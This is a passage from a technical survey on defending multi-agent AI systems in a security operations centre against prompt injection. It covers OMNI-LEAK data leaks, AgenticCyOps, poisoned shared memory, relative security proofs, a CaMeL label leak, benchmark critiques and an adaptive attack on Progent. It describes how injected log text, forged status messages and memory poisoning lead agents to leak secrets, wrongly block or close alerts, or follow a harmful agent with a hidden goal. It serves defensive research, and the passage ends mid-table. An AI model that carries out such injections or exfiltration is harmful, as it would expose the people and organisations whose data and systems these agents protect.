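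Triedman and colleagues explain the weakness by distinguishing an agent's findings from its status messages, such as errors and progress updates. An orchestrator uses status messages to decide what to do next, so a false one can redirect it even when the findings are well protected. In a SOC, the software that runs a tool should therefore produce the error code. If the log agent writes "the search failed" in its own words, the supervisor can't tell whether the message came from the search tool or from a visitor.

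*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tests a similar attack on systems with access control. The orchestrator directs one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends email. Only privileged users can reach the table of social security numbers. The attacker plants text in a public table and waits for a privileged user to ask a routine question. The database agent then fetches the numbers, and the orchestrator has the email agent send them to the attacker. The access control works as designed, because the user is entitled to the data.

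The choice of model for each role made a large difference:

| Orchestrator | Database and email agents | Average requests per successful leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised these injections when it read them directly. But when GPT-4.1 mini read them first, its paraphrase hid the instruction's purpose, so the stronger orchestrator had nothing suspicious to detect. If a SOC can afford only one strong model, these results suggest using it to read the logs rather than to supervise a small model that reads them.

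Testing each agent separately would not have revealed every weakness. In a variant where the attacker wanted the numbers copied to the public table, Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them when it queried the database alone. When an orchestrator, also Claude Sonnet 4, directed it, the system leaked them about once in 78 to 500 requests, depending on the database. The tests used 2025 models and a fixed set of ten attacks, so the rates are weak evidence about current models or adaptive attackers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks still largely neglect attacks through messages between agents.

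### Why a report keeps its untrusted label

In the *OMNI-LEAK* tests, paraphrasing removed the signs of an attack but preserved its effect, so rewording cannot justify a higher trust label. Under the usual rule for model output, a report carries the labels of everything read by the model that wrote it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also assumes this.

Cai and Wen try to trace the influence of untrusted text more precisely in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for untrusted content that an agent has reworded, that has affected a decision, or that has passed through memory into a later session. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than a baseline modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint works offline, so it could help investigators learn why the supervisor blocked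 an address, but it would not prevent the block.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps an untrusted report out of the supervisor's context by returning it in a labelled container. The supervisor can pass the container on unopened, much like a variable in FIDES. Unlike a quarantined model, the subordinate may keep using tools after it reads hostile text, as long as its label permits each call. The log agent could therefore follow one search with another, so this approach suits investigations better than a reader with no tools.

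In *APPA* (2026), an ordinary agent starts a temporary branch to read untrusted material, so the design does not require a permanent team. The branch returns its result through a channel with a restricted format, and the branch's label does not affect the parent. A supervisor could open one branch for each set of log results and discard it afterwards.

A digital signature on the log agent's report proves which agent sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not make the report trusted, because a visitor may still have influenced the conclusion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed material, such as a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. That is reasonable when the signer wrote the content.

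### AgenticCyOps

Mitra and colleagues offer a more complete design for a SOC with several agents. They sort published attacks on multi-agent systems and conclude that all of them exploit one of two surfaces: the tools that agents use and the memory that they keep. Five principles protect these surfaces:

- authorised interfaces: agents use only approved tools with signed descriptions
- capability scoping: each agent has only the permissions its task requires
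- verified execution: something other than the agent checks a proposed action before it runs
- memory integrity and synchronisation: the system checks what enters shared memory and keeps updates consistent
- access-controlled data isolation: each agent can read only the parts of memory it needs

A central host directs four agents, each limited to one phase. The Monitor agent triages alerts, the Analyze agent investigates, the Admin agent carries out responses, and the Report agent shares findings and proposes better detection rules. In the web-server example, the log and endpoint agents would support the first two phases, and the response agent would belong to Admin. Each phase has a validation step, and failed validations go to an analyst. A separate agent controls access to memory.

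Mitra and colleagues claim that this design stops three of four example attack chains within the first two steps and removes at least 72% of exploitable trust boundaries. They acknowledge that both figures come from analysis on paper. They did not attack a running system or measure how much delay the checks add.

| Attack chain | Where the design stops it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile alert text leads the Monitor agent to request a change in user privileges | Step 2 | The agent's list of permitted tools |
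| A compromised Analyze agent stores a false account of an incident's cause | Step 1 | A comparison of the account with the evidence |
| A forged tool response leads the host to delete firewall rules | Step 2 | Message integrity checks and agreement between agents |
| The Report agent leaks data and sends false indicators to partner organisations | Step 1, only in part | Limits on what it can read and send |

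The first result is the most convincing, because ordinary software can compare a request with a list. The second depends on sound evidence. Suppose the log agent reports that the payment provider's address belongs to the attacker, citing log lines that the attacker wrote. The report is false but matches the evidence it cites. Limiting each agent to its phase does not help, because the Admin agent is allowed to block addresses, so the outcome depends on the final validation step.

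The 72% reduction in boundaries depends heavily on the system used for comparison. Mitra and colleagues count a boundary wherever one component accepts input from another without independent verification. In their baseline, all four agents can use all 16 tools, all 12 memory stores and each other, which produces 200 boundaries. AgenticCyOps has 56. Assigning each tool to one agent cuts the boundaries for tool calls from 64 to 16, and tool responses are counted separately, with the same reduction. These two changes account for 96 of the 144 boundaries removed. A SOC whose agents already had separate tools would gain much less. The count also gives a firewall command the same weight as a ticket search, so it doesn't measure how much the risk falls.

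The host is a weak point in the AgenticCyOps design as described, because it both plans with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and enforces authorisation. A designer who adopts AgenticCyOps should separate these jobs.

### Adding a second model as a validator

Verified execution leaves open what does the verifying. Mitra and colleagues mention a set of agents or a fixed program. A second model is attractive because it can judge questions that no simple rule covers, such as whether a proposed isolation fits the evidence. The benefit depends on how often the two models fail together:

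P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If two models each wrongly accept 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second model accepts half of the attacks that fooled the first, 5% get past both. Their failures are unlikely to be independent when they read the same log lines, because a good cover story can mislead both. Using models from different suppliers may reduce shared weaknesses from training, but both models would still read the same evidence.

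A validator can still catch ordinary mistakes. AIDA's Adversary, for example, looks for gaps in a proposed verdict, and AIDA performed well on alerts that nobody had manipulated. But Mitra and colleagues warn that attackers can target validators too, and that a compromised validator or a poisoned policy store can defeat the whole verification layer.

A supervisor may also ignore a correct objection. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on tasks such as tidying a workspace. Each supervisor directed four agents, one of which had a harmful private goal. When another agent's evidence contradicted the harmful agent, the supervisor still acted on the harmful agent's response in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 48.6% with one software package and 55.4% with another.

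Mao and colleagues report that the harmful agent kept its authority despite a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs, which a language model scored. But the orchestrators made poor use of good advice more generally. Even when they had to consult all four agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The label beside each agent, which indicated whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family, was part of the problem. Swapping these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. Hiding them worked most consistently of the three defences tested. Requiring verification before action helped only when the agent software returned enough evidence to the orchestrator.

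A validator in a SOC should therefore receive evidence from a different source. If the log agent reports a successful upload, the validator could check the endpoint agent's list of changed files. If the supervisor wants to block a second address, the validator could examine the load balancer's connection records. An intruder who controls web-03 may still be able to falsify the list of files.

The validator's powers also need limits. If it can approve a block, it becomes part of the trusted base, and if it can veto one, an attacker may try to make it refuse to block his own address. A safer design sends disagreements to an analyst and keeps any preapproved one-hour block in force meanwhile. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for tracking untrusted content between agents, sets a similar limit by letting a model's explanation point to relevant evidence but not authorise the release of data by itself.

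### Fixed checks on messages and rights

Ordinary software can check several properties of a message without interpreting the evidence. A report from the log agent might look like this:

```
from:      log-agent
case:      4712
label:     untrusted
finding:   request_succeeded = yes
address:   203.0.113.9
evidence:  log lines 88120 to 88134
```

The software that carries the message fills in the first three fields. It identifies the sender by each agent's own cryptographic key, so an agent cannot impersonate another in its text. The supervisor doesn't need to know which company's model produced the report. The policy can also check the sender's identity directly, so a mistake like o3-mini's confusion of agents 3 and 4 cannot change who is authorised.

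The remaining fields accept only certain kinds of values. *SafeFlow* uses a closed set of labels and rejects any other output. A SOC could check findings the same way, so that a report containing an extra sentence about isolating the server would be rejected. A rejected report should go through the same retry and escalation as any other refusal.

The software should also check delegated rights, which are permissions one agent passes to another for a task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each right to a purpose. The log agent could therefore receive the right to search for evidence in case 4712, but not use that right for another case or turn it into a right to block. *DelegateGuard* assumes that any agent that has read tool output, memory or a message may be acting for an attacker.

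*DelegateGuard* also requires cancellation to apply to tasks already in the queue. Suppose the supervisor queues a task to block a scanner, and an analyst then discovers that the scan was authorised and cancels the case. If the cancellation stops only the supervisor, the response agent may still run the task and block the scanner. The monitor should check that the case and the delegated right are still active immediately before the call runs.

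| Check | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | A message forged in another agent's name | A false report from the genuine agent |
| Message format | Hidden instructions and unexpected requests | A false value of the right type |
| Delegated rights | An action outside the task or after cancellation | A harmful action that the task permits |
| Second model | Some contradictions and implausible claims | A cover story that both models accept |

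The fixed checks should come first because their results do not depend on how persuasive the attacker is. A second model can then catch some of the false values and harmful permitted actions that pass those checks, but the designer should not treat it as a guarantee.

### False entries in shared memory

Agents that share memory can avoid repeating work. If the log agent records in March that an address belongs to an authorised scanner, the endpoint agent can use that fact in June. Attackers can also exploit shared memory. Mitra and colleagues point out that a corrupted memory entry can affect later sessions and other agents indefinitely, whereas a corrupted tool call fails once.

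Suppose the claim about the scanner came from a browser name that the attacker wrote. The supervisor correctly leaves the March alert open, an analyst blocks the address, and the case closes, but nobody deletes the log agent's note. By June the block has expired and the attacker returns, perhaps with an attack that contains no injection. The endpoint agent looks up the address and finds a note from another defensive agent saying that the address is harmless. If the endpoint agent stores its own conclusion, later agents will find two entries that seem to confirm each other, though both depend on the same browser name.

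AgenticCyOps checks entries when agents write and read them. Updates to detection rules and policies follow a single path with a validation step, and the stores keep earlier versions. For reading, Mitra and colleagues cite RobustRAG, which processes each retrieved passage separately before combining the answers. It can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned passages will not corrupt the result. But a visitor to a public server can generate thousands of log entries, so a SOC using this method would have to count independent sources instead of entries.

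A stronger protection is to keep the agents' notes separate from the records that authorise actions, such as the calendar of scans and the list of partners. The notes can suggest what to search for next, but they should never satisfy the rule for closing an alert. Each note should carry a trust label, source, case number and expiry date.

Each note should also record which earlier notes it depends on. When an analyst finds that the browser name was false, software can then withdraw the March note and everything derived from it, including the June conclusion. This does not reverse decisions that agents have already made using those notes, so the SOC also needs to record which notes each agent read in each case. Analysts can then reopen the affected alerts.

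## Stating and proving the guarantee

A reviewer can check whether a supervisor is secure by construction only if the designer has written down what an attacker can do, what he can observe and which outcomes the system rules out. For the web-server supervisor, the designer might make three claims:

1. No call from the supervisor makes the firewall block an address on the partner list.
2. No alert closes without a matching entry in the calendar of authorised scans or an analyst's approval.
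3. Injected text never makes the supervisor reveal secrets that it would otherwise have kept.

A single run in which the firewall blocks the payment provider would refute the first claim. The proof of that claim is by induction on the supervisor's calls and requires no knowledge of the model. At the start, the supervisor has blocked no partner. If that is still true after *n* calls, and the monitor refuses any call that would block a partner, then it is true after *n* + 1 calls. A similar argument proves the second claim. Both proofs assume that the monitor is correct and that the supervisor can reach the tools only through it.

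*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses this kind of induction for agents in general. A solver checks a formal version of the model's intent against human-written rules. The proof assumes that the model cannot alter the rules and that the formal version matches the intent. The second assumption covers the hardest part of the guarantee, because the paper concedes that translating open-ended language into formal terms is still a research problem. A SOC can mostly avoid this problem, because a call such as `block("203.0.113.9")` needs almost no translation.

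Arguments for the guarantee must not depend on the language model's behaviour, just as the trusted base must not include the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

The third claim, about leaks, is harder to state because it requires comparing runs with different secrets. If the supervisor looks up an address with an outside service, the lookup alone doesn't show whether a secret influenced it, since the supervisor might have made the same lookup whatever the secret was.

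### Why noninterference is too strict

Noninterference is the classical way to make that comparison. It requires that the attacker observe the same thing in any two runs where he sends the same text and only the secrets differ. If this holds, he learns nothing about the secrets.

Dongol uses a small example, Meeting Reply, to show why a useful agent fails this test. Alice authorises an assistant to reply with her availability to anyone who emails a meeting request. If an attacker sends an ordinary request to meet on Tuesday, the reply reveals whether she is free. What he observes depends on her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference while doing exactly what she asked.

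The usual remedy is declassification, which adds a list of what the agent may release. Someone has to write that list for each task, and it doesn't distinguish extra information an injection causes the agent to release from what the task would release anyway.

Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction is also too strict. Suppose the attacker's email instructs the assistant to send Alice's availability, and the assistant obeys. The attacker has learnt only what he would have learnt by requesting a meeting.

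### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Relative security compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

Relative security comes from work on processors that guess which instructions they will need and run them early. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this behaviour to extract secrets. A program is relatively secure if running instructions early leaks nothing that running them in order would not. For agents, the model that may obey prompt injections takes the place of the processor.

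For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be its secrets, Act(*r*) the text the attacker supplied and Obs(*r*) what he observed. Dongol's definition is then:

```
leak(r₁, r₂, s₁, s₂) means:
    Sec(r₁) = s₁  and  Sec(r₂) = s₂
    Act(r₁) = Act(r₂)
    Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The agent is relatively secure if, for all of its runs r₁, r₂
and all secrets s₁, s₂:
    leak(r₁, r₂, s₁, s₂)  ⇒  leak(v₁, v₂, s₁, s₂)
    for some runs v₁, v₂ of the reference agent, where v₁ starts with
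    the same memory and trusted inputs as r₁, and v₂ as r₂
```

A leak is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart by sending the same text in both cases. If he can tell two secrets apart with the real agent, he must also have some way to tell them apart with the reference agent.

Meeting Reply passes because the attacker may send the reference agent different text. The injection lets him distinguish two calendars, but he could also do this by sending the reference agent a genuine request. In a second example, Reset Code, the assistant also holds a password-reset code, and the injection makes it add the code to its reply. The assistant fails because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

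Dongol compares relative security with older properties on such examples. In the last column, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on an answer derived from private notes.

| Property | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Branch on a private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Delimited release, a form of declassification | Accepts, if the policy releases the calendar | Rejects, under the same policy | Rejects, under the task's policy |
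| Explicit secrecy, which FIDES enforces | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Relative security | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Letting the attacker change his text can make the guarantee too weak. Suppose a company's public page lets people check whether an address is on its block list. Any two different lists differ in at least one address, so an attacker can tell them apart by asking about that address. An injection that makes the agent email him the whole list would therefore count as relatively secure, even though the page reveals only one entry at a time. Dongol gives a similar example with a guessing game and offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the text sent to the reference agent may depend only on the text the attacker sent to the real one, so nobody can choose it to suit the secrets. A designer whose supervisor answers outsiders' queries should ask for the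 stricter version.

Relative security also preserves limits on disclosure. If the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, so does a relatively secure agent. The designer can therefore work out the limit for the reference agent, which never obeys injections and so is much easier to analyse.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools from an agent, typically once it reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure under these conditions:

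- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.
- The first untrusted read withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each instruction the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. The contents of its calls may depend on secrets.
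- The run ends.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the permitted calls that reach him, but not their timing.

The theorem then holds for every plan and for every way the model might read instructions into the text. The proof pairs each run of the real agent with one run of the reference agent. When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call and the reference agent waits. Otherwise, both agents take the same step and the monitor returns the same response to both, so the attacker's observations match.

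For an agent that loops forever, the guarantee also requires that the model eventually stop obeying instructions in untrusted text, because otherwise it might never return to its plan. The agent needs its tools back for the next task, but restoring them is safe only in a fresh session that clears everything the model has retained from untrusted text.

The single-call condition leaves many attacks outside the guarantee. For example, an injection that can run a small program to overwrite the plan's stored values can replace the body of a legitimate email with a secret, which the plan will then send. Dongol proves a version for injected programs, but it requires the system to discard whatever those programs write and the fence to cover their reads as well as their calls. Neither version covers injections that corrupt the model's answer when it does the plan's own work, such as summarising a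 log. Corrupted summaries are the supervisor's most common problem, so the designer needs a separate argument for them.

### Where the fence goes

Three of Dongol's examples contain the same three steps in different orders. The steps are reading an untrusted email, reading a secret, and calling `Lock`, which withdraws the agent's tool for sending messages.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
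|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret, before the lock takes effect |
| Middle Fence | Email, lock, secret | Private data already in memory when the run began |
| Early Fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

Agents often start with private data, such as notes from an earlier session, and under Middle Fence the model can send this data as soon as it has read the email. The design looks safe because the agent no longer has a tool for sending messages by the time it reads the secret.

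The fence has to take effect no later than the first read of untrusted text, because an injection in that text adds a call that the plan never contained, and the model may make that call at any point after reading it. This is earlier than the comparison with processors would suggest. In a processor, the leaking instruction is already in the program, so an engineer can put a barrier just before it.

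### An early fence around the supervisor

For the web-server supervisor, the first untrusted read may be the alert itself, because it contains the page the visitor requested. If the whole alert goes into the supervisor's context, the fence has to withdraw blocking, isolation and outside lookups before the investigation begins. The theorem covers only injected calls to tools that the fence withdraws, so if log search stays available, the designer has to show separately that an injected search reveals nothing to an outsider.

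A supervisor behind such a fence can read the evidence and show an analyst its assessment, but it cannot take the actions it was built for. A designer can restore some of these actions in other ways.

The plan could block the recorded address for an hour before searching the logs, provided the address doesn't belong to a partner. Dongol's Budget First also acts before reading. Its agent may send only one message and does so before reading the untrusted email, so no later injection can make it send another. With this order, the SOC would block addresses before seeing any evidence beyond the alert.

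The plan can also start a fresh session after the model has read the logs. An ordinary program could count the requests that succeeded, store the number, clear the model's context and restore the blocking tool. A rule in the plan could then use the stored number to decide whether to block. This fits the theorem because no model that has read the logs has access to the tool. If the plan used a model's written verdict instead of the count, an injection could corrupt it.

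The effect of limiting the number of actions also depends on their order. In Budget Race, the agent reads the email before it sends its one permitted message, and an injected call uses up the allowance by sending the reset code. If a SOC permits five automatic blocks an hour, an injection could use all five on unimportant addresses, leaving none for the attacker's own addresses.

### Twenty-five verdicts

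Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. The other six depend on a further condition: what the attacker can see, how the model behaves, or whether the system discards what an injected program writes. They include the approval of exact calls, which holds only if the attacker cannot observe timing. A verdict of "secure" often covers only the one attack in the example, so the count isn't a success rate for any kind of defence. Several cases bear directly on a SOC:

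| Case | Set-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlit Summariser | The agent marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model respects the marking |
| Stale Loop | A new trusted input restores the tools while an old email is still in the context | Leaks |
| Session Loop | Only a fresh session restores the tools | Secure |
| Allow-List | The agent may fetch only one approved web address | Secure against two attacks, but a third leaks |
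| Permission Probe | A secret setting decides whether an injected internal call succeeds | Secure if the attacker cannot see refusals |

The result for marked text holds for any marking that never turns two different texts into the same one. For every model that obeys the raw text, one can imagine another that obeys the marked text in the same way, and the definition has to allow for that second model. Real models may still respect markings, but a proof cannot assume that they do.

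In the third attack on Allow-List, the injection makes the agent fetch the approved page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden page, so an attacker who can tell whether a fetch went out learns whether the secret is 0, even though the permitted call contains nothing secret.

Dongol also modelled three reported attacks. In one, SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. Each later conversation began with an empty context and working tools, then loaded the attacker's instruction from memory. Treating the memory as untrusted restores the guarantee, because loading it then withdraws the tools. The false note about an authorised scanner would reach a SOC's agents by the same route.

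### What the computer checked

Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The development has about 31,600 lines in 89 files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped generate the theorems and proofs. Its involvement matters less than it would for an ordinary paper, because Isabelle rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

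Isabelle cannot check whether a definition describes what people care about, or whether a real agent behaves like the modelled one. Dongol checked the paper's definitions and theorems by hand against their Isabelle versions. The theorems are about a small language for plans, so a SOC still has to show that its own software matches that language.

Even without such a match, an engineer can turn each refutation into a test of a real system, because it supplies two secrets, a text for the attacker to send, and the observation that distinguishes the secrets.

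### Seven assumptions about the deployment

The theorems apply only if the running system meets seven assumptions. The right-hand column gives ways a SOC might break them.

| Assumption | What it requires | How a SOC might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The supervisor chooses each step itself |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, one request at a time | A tool opens its own network connection |
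| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The SIEM puts the whole alert in the first prompt |
| Silent denials | A refusal has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message reaches the visitor |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | The analyst's screen loads an image from a link in the log |
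| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text | Notes from an earlier case load automatically |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan trusts | Outsiders can add entries to the scan calendar |

Trusted execution is the assumption that current supervisors seem most likely to break. In many agents, the model picks each call after reading the result of the previous one, so there is no plan apart from the model's choices. Dongol leaves these agents out of scope because nobody can say what the reference agent would have done.

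### What relative security leaves out

Dongol also excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. For a SOC, this is the most serious gap. Suppose an attacker puts an injection in his browser name that makes the supervisor close the alert about him. If closing the alert sends him nothing, he has learnt no secret, and the supervisor may still be relatively secure. The same can be true if the supervisor wrongly blocks the payment provider. The first two claims at the start of this section therefore need their own proofs, even if the third is proved.

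The theory doesn't cover systems of several agents, so a proof about the log agent does not extend to the supervisor that reads its reports. It doesn't cover side channels either, apart from the timing and refusals that some of its attackers can observe. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the query. An attacker who has broken into a threat-intelligence service could read the supervisor's query before choosing an answer, and the model of the agent cannot represent this.

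Relative security compares an agent's leaks with those of a reference agent running under the same monitor. A monitor that refuses every call passes this test, because neither agent can send anything. A proof of relative security should therefore come with a measurement of how many legitimate tasks the system still completes.

Tightening the monitor can also break the guarantee. Suppose the plan sends a report to the attacker by design, and an injection can leak the same report through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the designer removes the sending tool but still allows web requests, only the injected leak remains, and the agent is no longer relatively secure. Combining safe parts can break the guarantee too. One of Dongol's agents is secure if it can only read email and secure if it can only fetch pages, but it leaks if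 it can do both. A SOC therefore has to redo the proof whenever it changes the supervisor's tools.

### Proofs for models that write their own code

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a guarantee that also covers agents whose model generates and runs code. The guarantee is again noninterference, but applied to labels. Whatever program the agent runs, data above an observer's label cannot influence the results that observer may see. With trust labels, untrusted text can therefore affect only results labelled untrusted. If the tool for closing alerts accepts only trusted decisions, the theorem covers a form of hijacking that relative security does not.

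Their study of CaMeL shows why a proof is worth having. CaMeL tracks labels through branches, but they found a pattern it misses. Here it is adapted to a SOC with a secret list of watched addresses:

```
quiet  = True
listed = True
if address in watch_list: quiet = False
if quiet: listed = False
if listed: outside_lookup(address)
```

If the address is on the list, `quiet` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so `listed` stays true and keeps its public label. The last line makes the lookup, and whoever runs the outside service learns that the address is on the list. CaMeL relabels a variable only on the branch the program takes, and here the information comes from the branch it skips. CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks labels, lets an attacker repeat such a leak to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

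LLMbda stops a run when a secret condition would change a conversation with a public label. Whether a run finishes can therefore reveal something about the secret, and the theorem permits this leak but limits its size. If runs fail to finish with probability *d*₁ under one secret and *d*₂ under another, the statistical distance between what the observer sees in the two cases is at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2. This distance is half the sum, over all possible results, of the absolute difference between a result's probabilities in the two cases. With failure rates of 2% and 6%, it is at most 0.04. If every run finishes, it is zero, so the results reveal nothing about the secret.

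Endorsement is an explicit command in the calculus, so a reviewer can search for it. Endorsing untrusted data weakens the guarantee about trust but not the one about secrecy. An attacker therefore cannot use a careless endorsement to extract a secret, but may still be able to use it to get an alert closed.

Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in another proof assistant, Lean. The proofs cover the program that runs the agent and calls the model, which narrows the gap between the mathematics and the running system. Their test agent, Randori, first tries its plan on simulated tools, so that errors caused by hostile data never influence the code it finally runs. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks on and 66.7% with them off. The test used only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, and the margins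 of error are so wide that even those for 75% and 37.5% overlap.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs failed the security test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Randori's code is allowed to endorse untrusted data. The model chooses these endorsements before it reads anything hostile, but a wrong endorsement still lets untrusted data reach a sensitive tool.

### Judging an action by its context

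Label proofs depend on someone writing the right rules for each tool. Siu and colleagues try to define what those rules should achieve. They call an action secure only if it meets four conditions in its context, which includes the user's request, the history of the task, the agent's memory, the authenticated sources and a map of who may send data to whom:

- Task alignment: the user's objective is a permitted one, and the steps so far serve it.
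- Action alignment: this action serves the objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, or the action serves the objective anyway.
- Data isolation: every source of the data in the action may send data to its destination.

Indirect prompt injection is then an action that an unauthenticated source caused and that does not serve the user's objective. Unlike relative security, this definition can express the attack on the payment provider. It also permits an agent to follow a recipe from a web page when the user asks for this, and it covers an agent that drifts from its task without an attacker.

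To apply the conditions, a system needs five functions that nobody can implement exactly. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions, one traces each input to its source, and three evaluate objectives. In a SOC, evaluating objectives is the hard part. Closing an alert serves the analyst's objective if the activity was harmless, but whether it was harmless is what the supervisor is meant to determine.

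The combined formula is also flawed because its condition on sources never rejects an action by itself. The formula requires every action to serve the objective, and any action that does so automatically satisfies the source condition. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe page containing an instruction about which payment card a shopping agent should use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but their formula would accept it. It could also accept an injected instruction to block a decoy machine that the attacker rents, since blocking an attacking machine serves the SOC's objective. Deleting the second half of the source condition would fix both cases but would also forbid the agent from using the recipe.

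Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that they consider one agent acting for one user, leave out attacks on availability, and do not fully define when a series of individually safe actions becomes unsafe. They found that the attacks documented in 87 papers each violate at least one of the four conditions, but they do not claim to have proved the conditions sufficient. The formula also fits poorly when an attacker persuades the supervisor to do nothing, because it applies to the actions an agent takes.

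*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proposes a rival definition based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, given the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A SOC might send connecting addresses to a threat-intelligence company under contract, but sending customers' names to the same company would break the norms. This definition distinguishes cases that a plain "secret" label would treat alike, but the system has to know the norms, which language models still struggle to understand in depth, according to the paper.

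*AgentSecBench* (2026) measures noninterference instead of proving it. The adversary chooses the untrusted text, the defence transforms it, the model produces an output, and an evaluator checks whether the output reveals more than a stated allowance. This works for agents whose model chooses every call, because it needs no plan and no reference agent. One leak above the allowance refutes the claim of security, but passing every test shows only that the texts tried did not cause such a leak.

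## Testing the design against an attacker who knows it

The proof that the firewall never blocks a partner assumes a correct monitor and a complete partner list, and nothing in the proof checks either. Four kinds of failure can survive a valid proof. In the web-server example, they might look like this:

- Implementation error: the monitor compares addresses as text, while the firewall accepts a second way of writing the same address.
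- Wrong label: a wrapper marks an address the visitor supplied as trusted.
- Loose policy: the rule for closing alerts checks the calendar for the server and the time but not for the scanner's address.
- Harm outside the theorem: the supervisor writes a ticket that leaves out the intrusion.

Garby and colleagues advise reviewers to look most closely at the places where a design relaxes its guarantee. The restricted answers in FIDES are one example, and a SOC that relies on them has to test them itself.

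Some of this testing can be done without a successful injection, because the guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the supervisor outputs. The tester can replace the supervisor with a program that proposes the worst calls it can construct, such as a block on every partner in every address format. The guarantee fails if any of these calls blocks a partner. FORGE's monitor typically decides in under a millisecond, so the program could try millions of calls overnight. To find wrong labels, the tester also has to send marked text through the real log pipeline. Testing for suppression requires the real model, because suppression depends on how that model reads the evidence.

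### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Many of the published figures for these designs come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace. It combines each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 test cases. Banking, for instance, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which gives 144 cases.

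In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The benchmark puts an injection in the file, which might tell the agent to send money to the attacker's account. The agent works through the task with simulated tools, and AgentDojo checks separately whether it completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. These checks give the utility under attack and the attack success rate. A run without injections gives the ordinary utility.

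The usual AgentDojo attack is a fixed text that presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many newer models have been trained on this text. The attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would look excellent on that model.

The utility score can mislead too. AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, and few require the agent to change its plan. Li and colleagues add that its documents rarely contain instructions the agent ought to follow, so a defence that ignores every instruction in them loses little utility. A further problem for a SOC is that AgentDojo mostly counts harmful actions and leaks as successful attacks. If an agent wrongly does nothing, it fails the user's task, but the benchmark doesn't record a successful attack.

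### The retest of Progent

Progent's developers attacked its policy-writing model and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, with every attacker goal, and ran the set three times. They left out the travel setting because the small model kept getting stuck in very long loops.

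The adaptive attack targeted the policy writer, the one part of Progent that relies on a model's judgement. It presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised. The table gives mean attack success rates over the three runs.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
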